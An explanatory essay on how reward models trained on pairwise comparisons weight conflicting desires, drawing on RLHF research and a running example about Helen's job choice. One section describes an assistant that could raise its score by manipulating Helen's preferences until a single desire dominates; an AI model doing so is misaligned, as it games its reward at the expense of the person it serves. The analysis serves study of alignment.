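Annotators look at two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns to predict their picks by giving every response a single score, and developers then adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce responses with high scores. The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which u is the score:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

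This is the random-error model that researchers use to infer rewards from behaviour, applied to two options.

The formula assumes that a single set of scores lies behind all the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when this is false. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the annotator is or which goal she had in mind. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

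Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, which here means an option's average chance of winning a comparison. Fitting the model adjusts each option's score until its predicted wins match its actual wins. A small penalty on extreme scores makes the match slightly inexact but doesn't affect the order. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the option that wins most often gets the highest score.

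Suppose an assistant learns which job to recommend by repeatedly asking Helen to compare two jobs, and one of her desires decides each answer. If the deciding desire concerns her career in 50% of comparisons, her mother in 30% and her novel in 20%, the job abroad (A) beats the post near her mother (B) 70% of the time, because the desires about her career and her novel both favour it. A beats the part-time work (C) 50% of the time. Adding 0.7 and 0.5 gives A a Borda score of 1.2, which is also its average under the points version of the Borda rule.

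| How often career, mother and novel are uppermost | A: job abroad | B: post near her mother | C: part-time work and the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| One third each | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight of a desire is therefore how often it is active when someone asks, not how strong it is. If every score in the mother row of Helen's original table were tripled, B would average 7.4 and A 5.2 in the 50–30–20 case. But her comparisons would be the same, so the reward model would still rank A first.

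These shares depend on when the assistant asks its questions. Helen's answers will probably reflect mostly her career desires if it asks her at work, but not if it asks just after she has phoned her mother. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar possibility about paid annotators, whose answers may shift systematically as their state changes during a session. Equal shares would leave the three jobs tied, as they were when the Borda rule counted each desire once.

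### Which pairs she compares

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Helen's example also assumes that the pair she sees doesn't affect which desire is foremost in her mind, though any pair that includes the post near her mother could easily make her think of her mother.

The result depends on drawing pairs with equal probability. In the 50–30–20 case, suppose the assistant asks Helen to compare B with C three times as often as each of the other pairs. She answers every question as before, but because B wins 80% of its comparisons with C, the extra comparisons raise its fitted score above A's. The designers' choice of how often to ask about each pair would change the recommendation, even though they had learned nothing new about Helen.

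Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig raised a further complication, according to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an enormous range of related responses, and it changes while developers are still collecting comparisons. The survey also notes that an option can beat every other one head to head and still lose under the Borda count. If Helen were thinking mainly of her career 52% of the time and of her mother the other 48%, A would beat both rivals in 52% of comparisons. But B would have the higher Borda score, 1.48 to 1.04, because it always beats C. One could defend B as a compromise, since it never ranks last, but Helen was never asked how much she values compromise.

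Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count usually ranks options by their average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. Helen's answers don't vary in this way, because each change in her uppermost desire favours particular jobs. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

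Ratings would help, since fitting a model to them by least squares recovers the average. But Helen would have to use the rating scale in the same way whichever desire was most on her mind, so that an 8 for her career meant as much as an 8 for her mother. She could not find that exchange rate by introspection. Ratings may also conflict with direct comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a simple check of whether the ratings of two responses imply the same winner as a direct comparison. People who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other would fail an equivalent test.

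### How much comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly training on comparisons can serve a varied population. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that each person's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number β for how reliably she picks the option she likes more. If each person contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

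(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only about 39% of the possible average utility. Standard training does worse, with a distortion of at least about β for large β. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the chatbot close to an earlier version of itself, as they usually do. With some ways of sampling pairs, the distortion has no upper limit. These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how much utility actual chatbots lose.

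The results concern many people, but we can apply them to Helen by treating each of her desires as a person. Gölz and colleagues note that enough comparisons from someone with fixed utilities would reveal those utilities up to a constant. Much of the loss therefore comes from mixing answers without knowing whose they are. If Helen reported which desire she had most in mind each time, a model could fit separate scores for her career, mother and novel. These scores would measure how reliably each desire decides her answers. To add them up, we would have to assume that equal reliability means equal strength. Gölz and colleagues make this assumption about people by using the same β for everyone.

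*Nash learning from human feedback* provably achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a lottery over the options that no other lottery would beat on average, instead of fitting one score per option. Suppose Helen's desires are uppermost 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. A then beats B in 65% of comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%. The Borda scores are A 1.05, B 1.10 and C 0.85, so standard training always recommends B. Given the same answers, and without any requirement to stay close to an earlier version, Nash learning recommends A 50% of the time, C 30% and B only 20%.

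A system that knows something about its users can also give them different lotteries. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that gives each of several overlapping groups the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A similar system could treat Helen at work and Helen at home as members of different groups. This would suit her choice of coffee, because she can drink one kind in the morning and another at night, but not her choice of job, because she can't change jobs with her mood.

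### Annotators who disagree with themselves

In the 50–30–20 case, Helen prefers A to C in half of her comparisons because her career is her main concern half the time. She would also choose A about half the time if she had no preference between them and answered at random. A reward model fitted to her answers can't distinguish a real conflict between her desires from indifference unless it has other information.

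Annotators often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that did not. Ten participants repeated some of these comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Weak preferences seem to be less stable, though ten people are too few for precise estimates.

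The researchers therefore used only the "much better" judgements for their reward model. This removes some noise but gives every slight preference a weight of zero. If someone had many slight preferences for one kind of answer and a few strong ones for another, only the strong ones would count.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in two existing sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 19.9% of these pairs the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's routine greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

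Ghafouri and colleagues treat these cases differently. They doubt that anyone has a real preference about a routine greeting, so the ratings are no evidence of what the person values. The answer about Kanye West could look either balanced or evasive, so they think the person rating it constructed a preference each time from whichever aspect came to mind. Averaging makes sense for constructed preferences, since choosing one option in 75% of contexts may express a weak preference for it, but it makes less sense when the person had no preference.

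In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, people's ratings of similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect how harmful the requests are. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, ratings still differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

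Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, because the more consistent annotators tended to rate requests as more harmful. This correlation may be partly arithmetic, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

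The contradictions reportedly persist among people who pass attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that annotators are careless. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were, and their answers were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay. The tasks and people were different, so this is only weak evidence that preferences are less stable than other judgements.

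Ghafouri and colleagues are right that developers should check whether answers express preferences before combining them. But filtering for consistency also changes the weights. If Helen agonises over her mother and gives different answers on different days, the filter may remove those answers. Her mother would then count for less because Helen finds the question hard.

### Feeds that learn from engagement

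Many systems never ask people what they prefer. Social media feeds mostly learn from what users click on, share and watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this could go wrong even if a platform cared only about its users. They divide a user into an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a deliberate self, which decides whether to visit and leaves when it can. The expected results of a visit are:

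net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, and W is what that self could gain elsewhere in the same time. After each item, q is the chance that the deliberate self still wants more, and p is the chance that the impulsive self does. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", the quality that makes people keep eating potato crisps. Once the deliberate self has had enough, it gains nothing from further items and loses W on each one until the impulsive self stops wanting more.

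If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, raising p has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Above 5/6 (about 0.83), a visit would leave the user worse off, so she stays away. A platform that maximised session length would stop just short of that point, where she gains nothing from visiting. Session lengths alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because sessions also get longer when she values the content for longer. Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that hooks the impulsive self may also be more valuable to the deliberate one. In another of the paper's examples, some moreishness is best for the user, but maximising engagement still goes too far.

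Kleinberg and colleagues count only the deliberate self's utility in their model, and they acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective. That choice fits someone who wishes she had stopped scrolling an hour ago, but it fits Helen less well if she watches television because she needs the rest.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

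Overall, users rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The engagement feed's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. The audit therefore supports the worry about engagement for political content but not for feeds as a whole.

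Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had collected. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. A real feed of this kind might behave differently, because the study had so few tweets to choose from and about half of them had been selected for engagement. Still, asking people what they want means using the weights they give their desires when filling in a survey instead of when scrolling, and that choice needs to be justified.

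### Systems that change what people want

So far, the system has learned how often each desire is uppermost without changing how often that happens. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change or conflict between contexts. The problem is worse if the system causes the change. Micah Carroll has also studied systems that can influence the preferences used to score them.

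Scoring Helen's assistant on how often the job it recommends wins her comparisons would reward it for changing her desires. When her desires have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, its best recommendation is A, which wins 60% of the time. If its messages kept mentioning her mother until the shares became 30%, 50% and 20%, it could recommend B, which would win 65%. If it could keep her career uppermost all the time, A would win every comparison. An assistant gets the top score by leaving Helen with one desire, no matter which. Training favours whatever raises the score, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

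Scoring the assistant by Helen's later preferences rewards it for producing preferences that are easy to satisfy. Scoring it by her original preferences would remove that incentive, but it would also ignore changes she might welcome, such as discovering that she loves research. Averaging the two requires weights for her earlier and later selves, and Pettigrew found that rationality places almost no limits on those weights.

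### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that someone prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range indicates that people's answers depend on something the model has no record of.

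They tested the method on data in which some annotators had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each annotator had used. The share of variation that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which indicated that the model was missing information that affected the annotators' choices.

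Another test used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers in the usual way, but only 13.4% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their range. The improvement therefore came from the more cautious ranking rule, which only slightly reduced the model's accuracy about helpfulness.

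That rule is another way of setting weights. If the model had Helen's original scores and the 50–30–20 shares, ranking the jobs by the bottom 1% would give a three-way tie, because each job scores 0 for one of her desires. Ranking them by the 25th percentile would put B first, with 4 against 0 for the others. At the 60th percentile, A would win with 10. The range of scores shows that A is a gamble between her desires, but someone must still decide how cautious to be by choosing a percentile.

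Another approach is to give the model the missing context. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* supplies the facts that an assistant has stored about a user, scores each pair of responses on a dozen features such as relevance and unwarranted assumptions, and fits an explicit weight to each feature. The resulting model predicted people's clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without these fitted weights. But when a chatbot received ordinary instructions to use the stored facts where relevant, people preferred its answer 38.7% of the time and the answer without them 41.9%. Explicit weights are easier to inspect than hidden ones, but the model fits one set to all its annotators, so it would predict Helen's preferences with weights fitted to other people's choices.

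### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be designed to follow standards suited to its social role, rather than to satisfy preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a system with a narrower task would follow the standards for that task.

This would solve several of Helen's problems. A good careers adviser would describe each job accurately, correct Helen if she mistook an administrative post for a research post, and not play on her guilt about her mother. An assistant can follow these standards without deciding how much her career and her novel should count. The standards also rule out simplifying her desires in order to improve the assistant's own score. People who disagree about how to live can still agree on how an adviser should behave, much as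 opponents in a lawsuit can accept the same rules of evidence.

But standards can conflict too. Suppose Helen shows the assistant a weak chapter of her novel. Honesty favours telling her so, while encouragement favours helping her to keep writing. If neither response is better, and making the honest one slightly gentler still doesn't make it better than the encouraging one, the two responses are incommensurable by the same test that applied to her jobs.

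Wang gives an example of the same difficulty in a role that is specified in detail. When a donated liver becomes available, a system can rank patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone has fixed the penalty, the ranking is automatic. A smaller penalty gives people in different regions more equal access, while a larger one reduces transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Researchers have simulated hundreds of such rules and can discard any that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. They leave the choice among the rest to policymakers.

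A standard could require the system to return hard choices to a person, which seems right for Helen's job. Wang thinks this is not enough in many settings, and that current systems can't reliably identify which choices are hard. A system that lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives would list both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake does better on one objective. To identify this choice as easy, the system needs an estimate of how much each objective matters. So role standards avoid many questions about weights, but not the ones that arise when the standards conflict.

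### Recording the reasons for a desire

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a ranking doesn't show why someone holds it. A person who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and her ranking is the same in either case. They argue that corrections such as counting only informed preferences bring in judgements about value from outside the ranking. They also doubt that written principles are enough, because a list of phrases doesn't specify what a value is or how values are related.

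One proposal is to build *thick models of value*, which would record how a person's values support one another and distinguish those values from cravings, passing fashions and the effects of manipulation. If someone asks for advice about her health, for instance, an assistant might establish that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Such a model would work like a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. It would limit what counts as a value but leave people free to choose their own.

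This would help with double counting, because the assistant would have a record of which things Helen wants only as a means to others. It couldn't learn that from her comparison of two jobs, however often she repeated it.

The model also needs a test for what counts as a value, and the outcome can depend on that test, as it did when Helen's meta-preference put her moral values above her tastes. Edelman and colleagues would rely on what people endorse after reflection, but people who reflect carefully can still reach different equilibria. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so there is little evidence yet about how well it separates values from other wants.

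Even a model that drew this line perfectly would probably keep Helen's ambition, her love for her mother and her wish to write, because these are the kinds of desires it is supposed to protect. Her reasons might show that two of these desires conflict less than she thought, for example if she wants a career mainly to pay for her mother's care. But if she values each for its own sake, even a complete record of her reasons would not determine how much of one she should give up for another.
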